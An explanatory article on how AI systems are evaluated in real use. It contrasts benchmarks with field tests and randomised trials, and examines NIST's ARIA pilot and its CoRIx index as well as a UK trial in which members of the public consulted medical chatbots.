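# Evaluating AI systems in actual use: what is measured, who benefits and who is harmed

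## What it means to evaluate an AI system in use

Evaluating an AI system in use means finding out what happens to the people who work with it or are subject to its decisions. In most AI testing, developers instead run a model on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, without real users. Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat. Evidence from hospitals, welfare offices, workplaces and schools takes longer to collect and is harder to interpret, because a system's effects there depend on people and organisations that differ from place to place.

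A *deployed system* consists of the model, its interface, its users, the rules for acting on its output and the organisation running it. In a *field test*, people use the system for realistic tasks, or it runs inside the real workflow. Field tests can give different results from other tests of the same product. Medical chatbots that did well when tested alone did much worse in a trial with members of the public. NIST, the US standards institute, has run a pilot that tested the same applications with scripts, attackers and ordinary users.

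### How a benchmark score comes about

An evaluator collects questions with accepted answers, gives the questions to the model and marks each output by a set rule. A second language model often does the marking. The score is usually the share of correct outputs. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks for generative AI treat each question and reply in isolation and depend on tightly structured outputs such as multiple choice.

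The resulting percentage can be used to estimate two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions from which the set is sampled. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Different patterns of results can also produce the same average. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the task about simple tables, results for any one question were fairly consistent but varied a good deal between questions. On the logic task, results were less consistent for any one question but varied less between questions.

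Evaluating an AI system in use also means looking beyond the model's answers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) examined two systems, one of them a tool that a public agency was testing for allocating housing assistance. A benchmark could show how often such a tool's predictions match past records. It would not cover the staff, who may misread or overrule a prediction, or the workflow, in which a good prediction can arrive too late to matter. It would also leave out the decision about who gets help and who waits, and the people in need of housing, who never use the software.

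*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), which used a language model to help sort the contents of health benchmarks, found that the benchmarks systematically omit the situations most likely to cause harm, including care for vulnerable populations. An overall score doesn't show that these situations are missing.

### Measures and proxies

When reading any result from real use, it helps to ask what the evaluators measured, what they compared it with, and for whom the result holds.

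A *process measure* describes how people did the work, such as the quality of a clinical note or the speed of a reply. An *outcome measure* describes what happened to the people concerned, such as whether they recovered, learned or got the job. Outcomes can take months to appear and may be in another organisation's records, so evaluators often use a *proxy*, a quantity they measure because the one that matters is hard to measure.

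*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) describes how studies come to use what a digital platform already records, such as whether people engage with health messages, as their outcome. Finding out whether the messages improved anyone's health would cost more. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to set out the evidence that links the recorded outcome to people's welfare, and to weigh the cost of better data where that link is weak.

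A proxy can be sound if it has a proven link to the outcome it stands for, and drug trials sometimes rely on such proxies. The problem is using a proxy when nobody has checked that link. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 documented deployments and found fluency being used as a proxy for correctness, with fabricated citations as one result. They also describe evaluators measuring how well people perform with an AI and treating the result as lasting ability, although those people may do no better, or worse, once the AI is gone.

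### Comparison groups and trials

A *comparison group* is a set of people or cases that an organisation handles without the system, and it shows what would have happened anyway. In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign people or cases to the system or to the comparison group. The two groups then differ only by chance and in whether the system is used.

Organisations that cannot or will not randomise tend to compare outcomes in the months before and after launch. Wilder and Zhou describe a hypothetical case in which outcomes were already improving before launch. A before-and-after comparison makes the whole gain look like the system's effect. But outcomes after launch were worse than the earlier trend would have predicted, which suggests that the system did harm. Wilder and Zhou argue that such studies should at least report the trend before launch and any change in the mix of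 people.

The same problem lurks in a formula that Mondal and Bhardwaj propose for the usefulness of a system:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of indicators of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. "Before" can mean either the person's level before any contact with the system or what the same person could do unaided at the same point in time. The first reading gives a before-and-after comparison, which can't isolate the effect of an AI tutor because a pupil usually learns something over a school term without one. The second is the right quantity for judging assistance, but nobody can observe one person with and without help at the same moment. Both readings therefore require a comparison group.

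Randomising individuals makes little sense for some systems. If a tool runs across a whole hospital or school, researchers have to randomise hospitals or schools. A tool that rations something scarce is even harder to evaluate, because it works on a whole population at once. The ideal trial would compare several populations, but the partner organisation may have only one.

Chance affects the results of even a good trial. A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that expresses this uncertainty. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

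### Averages and subgroups

The *average effect* is the mean difference a system makes across everyone in the study. A *subgroup effect* is the difference it makes for one kind of person, site or job. Evaluators find subgroup effects by *disaggregation*, computing a measure separately for each group, site or position.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An office processes applications from 1,000 people and gets 20% wrong. It then adopts an AI tool that works well on the paperwork of 900 applicants but misreads the paperwork of the other 100.

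| Group | People | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 180 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| Smaller group | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 130 (13%) |

The overall error rate falls from 20% to 13%, and a report that gave only this figure would describe a success. Errors in the smaller group have doubled. The average effect is each group's effect weighted by its share of the people:

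0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (+20) = −7 percentage points

The smaller group makes up only a tenth of the applications, so it has little effect on the overall error rate. Even if the tool got all 100 of that group's applications wrong, the office would make 190 errors in total, and its overall rate would still improve, to 19%. An office that looks only at the overall rate would also miss a better option. If it used the tool for the 900 and the old procedure for the 100, it would make only 110 errors, provided that it can tell the two groups apart and may lawfully treat them differently.

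The rise in errors is a *distributional harm*, one that falls more heavily on some people than on others, whatever the average effect. Such harms are also harder to establish statistically. If the figures came from a randomised trial with a comparison group of the same size and make-up, the 95% interval for the overall improvement would run from about 4 to 10 percentage points, and the interval for the smaller group's rise in errors from about 8 to 32. If the smaller group had only ten people in each arm of the trial, with two errors in the comparison arm and four with the tool, the error rate would still double, but the interval would run from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 59, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

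A small study that finds "no significant difference" between groups is weak evidence that the system treats them alike. If researchers search through many subgroups after collecting the data, some will look different by chance. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to register their subgroup analyses publicly beforehand.

Evaluating a system that sorts people requires two more measures. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, such as a job interview. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the target trait whom the system flags anyway, such as honest claimants whom a fraud model sends for investigation. Even when the false positive rate is low, most of the people flagged can be innocent. If 10,000 claimants are honest and 100 are not, a model that flags all 100 dishonest claimants and 5% of the honest ones will send 600 people for investigation,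 500 of them honest.

Evaluating a system in use also means counting the cases it misses. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients.

### Who gains and who loses

Before evaluators can break a result down, they need some idea of whom to look for. These people recur across very different systems:

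- users, who put the question or read the recommendation;
- people decided about, such as patients, job applicants and benefit claimants, who may not know that a system took part;
- people displaced or never reached, such as a worker whose tasks go to the software, or someone who gives up on a service that has moved into an app;
- the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system and collects any saving in time or money.

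A patient who consults a chatbot is both its user and the person whose health is at stake, but when a doctor consults it about a patient, the doctor is the user. People whom a system never reaches are the easiest to overlook, because they appear in neither its logs nor its user satisfaction surveys. An evaluation also needs to count the operator's gains separately, because saved staff hours are a real benefit, but whether clients share in it depends on how the organisation uses the hours.

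Kim and colleagues turn this search into a procedure for outsiders. They call it assurance, a term from accounting, and apply it to both the process behind a system and the results. The assessors interview people in six roles, from the leaders who commission a system to the "impacted communities" who feel its effects. They ask deployers, the staff who pilot the system and fit it into existing work, how they determine whom it benefits and harms in real use. End-users explain how they use the output to make a decision. Members of affected communities say how the model could affect them and what part they play in assessing it.

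The assessors then grade the answers on four levels. In the row for impact assessment, a team that has never examined who gains and who loses gets the lowest grade. The highest grade requires an evaluation of all potential impacts, intended or not. A companion row grades results by whether the positive impacts outweigh the negative. The invented office tool would pass that test because it avoids 90 errors, even though it adds 20. Only the top grade also requires suitable mitigation for any harm, including harm to a minority.

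Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on the housing tool and on a private firm's system for tagging documents. They interviewed 11 people, none of them from an affected community, and collected no data on the systems' results. One housing worker who used the tool wanted to know how it affected the people it served but had found no way to get concrete information. The same worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. An outside expert doubted that companies would agree to such an examination. The trial is decent evidence that the questions reveal what an organisation doesn't know. Finding the answers takes outcome data, which outsiders can rarely obtain unless the law requires organisations to share it.

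### What benchmarks are for

Benchmarks are still useful, but researchers disagree about how much to rely on them. In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) would use benchmarks only to find candidate models or methods, never to justify deployment. They want more prospective studies, which collect data as care takes place instead of from old records. They argue that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past records have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have brought clinical benefits. But if systems with modest results can help patients, choosing candidates by benchmark will sometimes exclude useful ones.

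The machine-learning researcher Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, thinks the two camps are mostly arguing about different questions. A developer who wants to know which of two models is better needs a compass, meaning a rough comparison. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, meaning a score whose actual level is meaningful. Koyejo's main evidence is a 2019 retest of image classifiers on new pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard image collection, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

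Similarly, in health care, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that rankings of algorithms largely carried over from randomly generated prediction tasks to clinically meaningful ones, and from one dataset to another. The second finding is preliminary because it rests on only two datasets, and the paper still reserves clinically meaningful tasks for questions about deployment. Koyejo also concedes that developers who train towards a particular test can distort the ranking of models as well as their scores.

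The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A team that misreads an evaluation while developing a system loses a training cycle, but a system wrongly certified as ready reaches people who had no say in how it was evaluated. A company can run a pilot before it commits to a system, whereas a regulator often has to judge from public evidence, and developers have a strong incentive to optimise for whatever test the rule names.

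Koyejo and Zhang and colleagues agree on the practical point that a benchmark may guide the search, but a high score does not justify release. It is still unclear how far better benchmarks could close the gap. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divide the assumptions behind a score into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients phrase questions as doctors do, and a better benchmark can correct them. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, such as whether they follow the advice, and testing them requires behavioural studies or trials. The researchers applied this division to the trial of medical chatbots and attributed about half of the shortfall to each kind.

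That even split deserves some caution because it comes from a single trial. The half attributed to outcomes is what remained after two corrections to the task, and a third correction might have reduced it. The principle is better supported than the number, since stored conversations don't record what patients did afterward.

Raman and colleagues make an exception for fields such as coding, where a test can reproduce the conditions of use. Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases weaken this exception, because they include code that scored well on standard tests but still contained security flaws. Software tests also have to cover the property that matters to the people who will depend on the program.

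Limited resources are the best argument for relying more on benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Trials are slow and so far rare. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, Rudzicz (2026) cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on large language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

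## NIST's pilot: the same applications tested by script, by attackers and by ordinary users

Asking people to try a system on set tasks is cheaper than a randomised trial and closer to real use than a benchmark. NIST did this in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). The results show how much the assessment of an application can depend on who is using it.

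### Three tasks, three kinds of test

The pilot had three tasks. A TV application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, a meal planner had to respect the user's diet and preferences, and a travel planner had to keep to the facts. NIST (2025) explains that these harmless tasks stand in for more serious risks. Spoilers represent private or dangerous information, unsuitable recipes represent harmful bias in personalised services, and invented landmarks represent confident false statements. The pilot did not test whether an application that withholds spoilers would also protect medical records, so its results are best read as applying only to the three tasks.

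Each task came with guardrails, which are rules about what the application must withhold and what it must provide. For example, a TV application breaks a guardrail if it reveals an ending or if it refuses to name an actor's other shows.

In the scripted tests, which NIST calls model testing, a single engineer usually ran a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner list had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations for a vegetarian, a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and a $50 budget. The TV list had three prompts about the series *Friends*. The travel list had five about a trip to Baltimore, one of which asked how the plan would change for a friend in a wheelchair.

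*Red teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, usually before the public gets access to it. NORC, a US research organisation, had five staff from outside the project team red-team a health-information assistant for people who care for older adults. NIST's red teamers tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. They then reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Red teaming can show that a determined person can cause a failure, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will run into one.

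For the field tests, NIST asked people to plan a meal or a trip of their own, or to find out about a series they were interested in. Before each task they had a practice session on any topic they liked. They could send as many messages as they wanted and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

### Annotators and questionnaires

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations. Most of them (964) concerned risk, including whether the application had broken a guardrail. Another 391 concerned how useful and up to date the replies were. The rest covered the course of the conversation, the quality of the content and the application's style, such as whether it sounded confident or persuasive.

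Annotators had to use judgement and often could not give a clear answer. Of the 964 initial judgements on guardrails, 185 were "yes", meaning a violation, and 445 were "no". In 111 cases the annotator could not tell, and in 223 an earlier answer had already ruled the question out. NIST also gives a smaller set of calibrated judgements, with 49 "yes" and 218 "no". Violations made up 29% of the clear answers in the initial set and 18% in the calibrated set. The two sets may contain different conversations, but a gap of that size is a reason not to treat the annotators' scores as exact.

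Field testers also rated, on seven-point scales, how helpful, clear, accurate, complete, satisfying and humanlike the applications' information was. They then said whether they had got what they needed quickly, whether they trusted the application, and whether it had revealed spoilers, suggested food that conflicted with their diet or given false travel information. Finally, they rated how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip, and to use the application again.

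### How the index works

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The pilot version covers only the risk that an application's output is invalid or unreliable. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which it calls a measurement tree because each number summarises the numbers below it. The paper's three examples, one for each task, draw on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

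The calculation has five steps:

1. Convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to the 0-to-10 scale.
2. For each question, combine the answers from all the conversations.
3. Combine the questions into one score for the annotators and another for the testers.
4. Average those two scores to get a result for each kind of test. The scripted tests have only an annotators' score.
5. Take the worst of the three results as the overall score.

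Steps 2 and 3 use the mean, but for field testing Greenberg and colleagues also list the median (the middle value when the numbers are in order). The published step 3 figures fit a median for the field testers and a mean for the annotators.

| Score | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted tests** (annotators only) | **0.72** | **2.29** | **6.30** |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
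| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming: combined** | **2.88** | **3.55** | **3.39** |
| Field tests: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field tests: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field tests: combined** | **2.36** | **4.29** | **2.80** |
| **Overall** (worst of the three) | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one describes a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates. The table therefore can't show that the travel planner is better than the meal planner, but readers can cautiously compare the three kinds of test within each column.

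For the travel planner, the red-teaming result is (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88. The field result, calculated the same way, is 2.36, and the scripted result is 0.72. The overall score is the highest of the three, 2.88. The scripted tests found almost nothing wrong with this application, while attackers and ordinary users found more problems. For the meal planner, the scripted result was by far the worst, at more than twice the field score. Scripted tests can therefore make a system look better or worse than it does in use, and no standard correction would turn a scripted score into a prediction of what users will experience.

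The three kinds of test used different questions, but annotators applied five of the same labels in all of them, including guardrail violations and out-of-date information. The pattern holds when only those five are averaged. The travel planner scores 0.72 in scripted tests, 3.04 in red teaming and 2.13 in the field, while the meal planner scores 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84 respectively.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may perform badly on isolated automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first can explain only a small part of the gap between the scripted and field results. Annotators judged both sets of conversations and scored the scripted ones at 6.30 and the field ones at 3.56. Users' milder opinions lowered the field result only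 from 3.56 to 2.80, so most of the gap must come from the conversations themselves.

The script gives some support to the other two explanations. Several prompts read like replies in a conversation, and the last one questions the absence of cheese from the ingredients. An application that handled each prompt separately would lack the context to answer it properly. Whatever the reason, a developer who saw only the scripted score might spend months fixing a problem that few users have. Annotators did find one problem, out-of-date information, to be worse in the field test, scoring it 5.12 there and 4.24 in the scripted test.

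### What the choice of summary does

Taking the worst of the three results is a choice, and another rule would give another verdict. With an average at the top, the meal planner would score:

(6.30 + 3.39 + 2.80) / 3 = 4.16

The score falls by a third, to below the middle of the scale. Greenberg and colleagues describe 6.30 as a moderate risk, but they use similar words for the TV application's 4.29 and give no cut-offs, so the meal planner might keep its label. But instead of appearing to do badly in one test, it would look middling in all of them.

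A good argument for the worst-case rule is that satisfying ordinary users should not offset serious failures under attack. But the rule also means that much of what happens in the field has no effect on the overall score. The meal planner's overall score would still be 6.30 if its field test had found no problems, or if its field score had doubled to 5.60.

The rule is also sensitive to chance, because the highest of three uncertain numbers is often too high by luck. The meal planner's overall score comes from a script of eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that its high scores are based on small samples.

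NIST intends readers to look beyond the top number. According to NIST's slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, the output of the index is the whole tree, and the method of summarizing it can vary. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, called a single number "often insufficient". He also expects future users to adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk, which would be sensible as long as they choose the rule before they see the results. In practice people quote the top number, so anyone who reports this index would do better to give the three test results side by side.

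The TV application shows a less visible effect of the summary. In its field test, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the users' own score was 5.00. To some extent, the annotators overlooked a poor experience. They estimated users' dissatisfaction at 3.06, while users' own answers put it at 5.00. Users also scored the application at 5.00 for unhelpfulness and for incompleteness. A score of 5.00 corresponds to the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so these users were lukewarm rather than angry.

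For spoilers, the difference was reversed. Users' score for having seen any was 0.0, while annotators scored guardrail violations in the same field test at 3.26. Someone who has never watched a series may not recognise a spoiler. Annotators also counted cases where the application withheld information it should have given.

The overall gap between users and annotators depends partly on the scoring rules' use of the median. The users' five question scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.0. Their median is 5.00, but their mean is 3.33, which is slightly better (lower) than the annotators' 3.58. With the mean, the application's field score would fall from 4.29 to 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would become its worst test.

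A median can also hide what a minority experienced. A median of zero for spoilers means that at least half of the testers strongly denied seeing any, but almost half could have seen one. With a meal planner, that minority could be the people with allergies.

### What the pilot could not find out

The field testers did tasks NIST had assigned, and little depended on the answers. Someone planning dinner for a child with coeliac disease has more reason to check a recipe, and more to lose from a mistake, than someone trying out a chatbot for a study.

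NIST also asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but didn't follow up to see whether they did. The trial of a clinical assistant in Kenya, covered later, did follow patients afterwards. The published index leaves out both the stated intentions and the answers about trust. NIST had no comparison group of people who planned a meal with a cookbook or a search engine, so the scores can't show whether the applications left anyone better off.

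In a 2024 overview of the programme, NIST said that it would look at "for whom" an interaction had a good or bad impact, and the *ARIA Design Document* repeats this aim. But NIST did not break down the published scores by kind of user, and the questionnaires that testers filled in after each task had no questions about their age, language, disability or experience with AI. There were 19 field testers, too few for a breakdown to mean much.

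A partial answer may still be possible. The meal planner's script already contains separate prompts for a vegetarian, a person with a nut allergy and a coeliac patient, and NIST could report the result for each. In the field tests, people told the application about their diets as part of the task, so annotators could sort those conversations by dietary need without collecting more personal data. A larger test could then show whether people with strict diets get worse advice.

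The results are also weaker because NIST decided only after testing which questions to include in the index. In future rounds, it plans to decide this while designing the questions. It is also exploring ways to weight the questions by importance and to carry uncertainty through to the final score.

### Proposals that go further

Several newer proposals address these gaps, but so far only the ARIA pilot has produced results. FRAME is still under development, CIRCLE is a framework with a hypothetical example, and NIST's two 2026 documents are guidance on designing evaluations.

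Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University, in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. Both helped write the design document for ARIA. They want to recruit remote panels of thousands of people to use commercial AI systems in realistic scenarios, while automated chatbot sessions run the same scenarios. This would fix a weakness of the ARIA pilot, in which the scripted questions were about hamburgers while the field testers asked about whatever they wanted to eat. If both used the same tasks, a gap between their scores would be better evidence of how scripts and people differ.

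FRAME would also record what people do with the output. Panel members would report when they corrected it, worked around it or gave up, and logs would show whether they overrode a recommendation or went back to their old way of working. Schwartz and Waters plan six families of measures. One covers differences between groups and may include success rates across languages and dialects, as well as the extra work some groups must do to get the same result as others. Measuring the extra work is especially useful because two groups can have equal success rates even if one needs twice as many attempts.

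FRAME also has limits. Its organisers would recreate workplaces with substitute tasks and specialised panels, such as nurses, and would not use an organisation's internal data. They could see how a nurse handles a doubtful answer but not what happens to a patient. Paying sponsors can pose the questions, although Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors will have no control over methods, analysis or publication. A sponsor could still avoid finding out which customers lose out by asking about something else.

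CIRCLE, from the same group, is a procedure for planning an evaluation. Its six stages are contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (*CIRCLE*, 2027) illustrate it with an imagined school considering a chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and the community first name their concern, in this case that teachers and pupils will rely on the chatbot too much. Evaluators then turn the concern into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn. They run a trial with teachers from different schools and compare its results with those of automated tests. Afterwards they discuss the findings with the people who raised the concern and keep monitoring the chatbot in use, including any differences between schools.

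Unlike the ARIA pilot, CIRCLE allows for comparison groups and for results broken down by group. Schwartz and colleagues also suggest recruiting extra people who do not use AI and giving their answers more weight, since a system can affect them too. They acknowledge that this is slower and more expensive than running a script, and that many teams could not do it alone. The school example is hypothetical, so it is unknown whether a school could do this in practice.

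NIST has moved towards helping others run evaluations. In September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier it had released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which was open for public comment until October 6, 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the draft, an organisation builds its own assessment from a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The draft includes an illustrative example.

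*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages in the process. An organisation sets out and organises its objectives, defines and builds its measurements, applies them, and then combines and questions the results. There is no standard list of tests to pass. Larry Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this because he has seen firms become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. NIST's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target.

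The same freedom is less reassuring for people outside the organisation, because the assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. A hospital or an employer that never sets out to learn whom its system harms could complete all four stages without finding out. Marks recommends asking what wasn't tested in any evaluation, but patients and job applicants can ask that only if the organisation lets them see the evaluation.

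## Medical chatbots used by the public

Unlike NIST's pilot, a British trial of medical chatbots had a comparison group and scored people's decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. Some used a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbot users were worse at working out what might be wrong and no better at deciding where to seek care.

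### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which information mattered.

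Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to the comparison group. Most people in the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

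Participants said which service they needed and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Their choice of service counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. Their list of conditions counted as correct if any of them was in the answer key, so a longer list was more likely to count as correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average.

### Where the correct answers got lost

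| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

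When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When a real person described the problem instead, that rate fell by 18 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. Command R+ scored lowest when given the full scenario and highest in conversation, although its lead in conversation could be due to chance. A model's benchmark ranking may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a medical chatbot.

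The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The odds are the number of people who named one divided by the number who did not. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the comparison group would have. The comparison group was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

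The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Across all four, 43% of answers were correct, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even alone, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall when people used them.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, but these chatbots mostly left users to decide what to say.

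The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave correct suggestions and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", though some users did spot errors and steer the conversation away from them.

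### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One test used 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing exam questions, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

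The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they did not indicate which scenarios users would do badly on. Noise may be part of the reason, as only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about brain haemorrhage. The more important reason is that an exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it, in medical language and with a list of options. Nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention or what to do with the answer.

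For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it each scenario, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three chatbots in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

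Simulated patients' success in a scenario was a poor guide to real users' success. For choosing an action, real users' success rate was an estimated 20 to 33 percentage points higher in a scenario where every simulated patient succeeded than in one where every simulated patient failed. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough, with only ten scenarios per model, but none is compatible with a one-to-one match.

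Two studies outside medicine also warn that simulated users can make AI systems look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, which inflated the success rates of the systems under test. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which draws on about 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas of use, compares whole sets of conversations because each simulated conversation can look realistic on its own while the set lacks the variety of real users.

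Simulated patients are still useful for finding crude faults in a chatbot before the public uses it. But a developer can only tell whether the simulation is realistic by collecting data from real users, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

### Newer models and people with real symptoms

The trial's most obvious weakness is that its models all date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that higher scores would necessarily help users. The participants were also not ill. A person in pain can answer questions about the pain that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to think clearly, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

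The importance of naming a condition is also debatable. Someone who goes to the emergency department with chest pain doesn't need to have diagnosed a blood clot. In a web summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no difference in how well people chose what to do.

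Other evidence on whether software helps people choose what to do is also mixed. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, had 600 people in Germany judge a case before and after reading advice about it. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, which shows that software can help. With advice from ChatGPT, the share went from 54.8% to 54.2%. Participants read a ready-made answer to a full description of the symptoms, so poor descriptions of symptoms can't explain ChatGPT's result. The data are from March 2024, which makes this trial even older than the British one.

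The best newer evidence concerns how chatbots collect information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 people described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots normally do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the list counted as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the person said a clinician had given them. The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn and versions that chose their own.

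This suggests that a chatbot can recover some of the information that users would otherwise leave out. But only 1,228 participants, or 9%, supplied a usable diagnosis, and the study had no group without a chatbot. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. In the British trial, at least as much was lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's answer as in the step before, and a better interview would not necessarily fix that.

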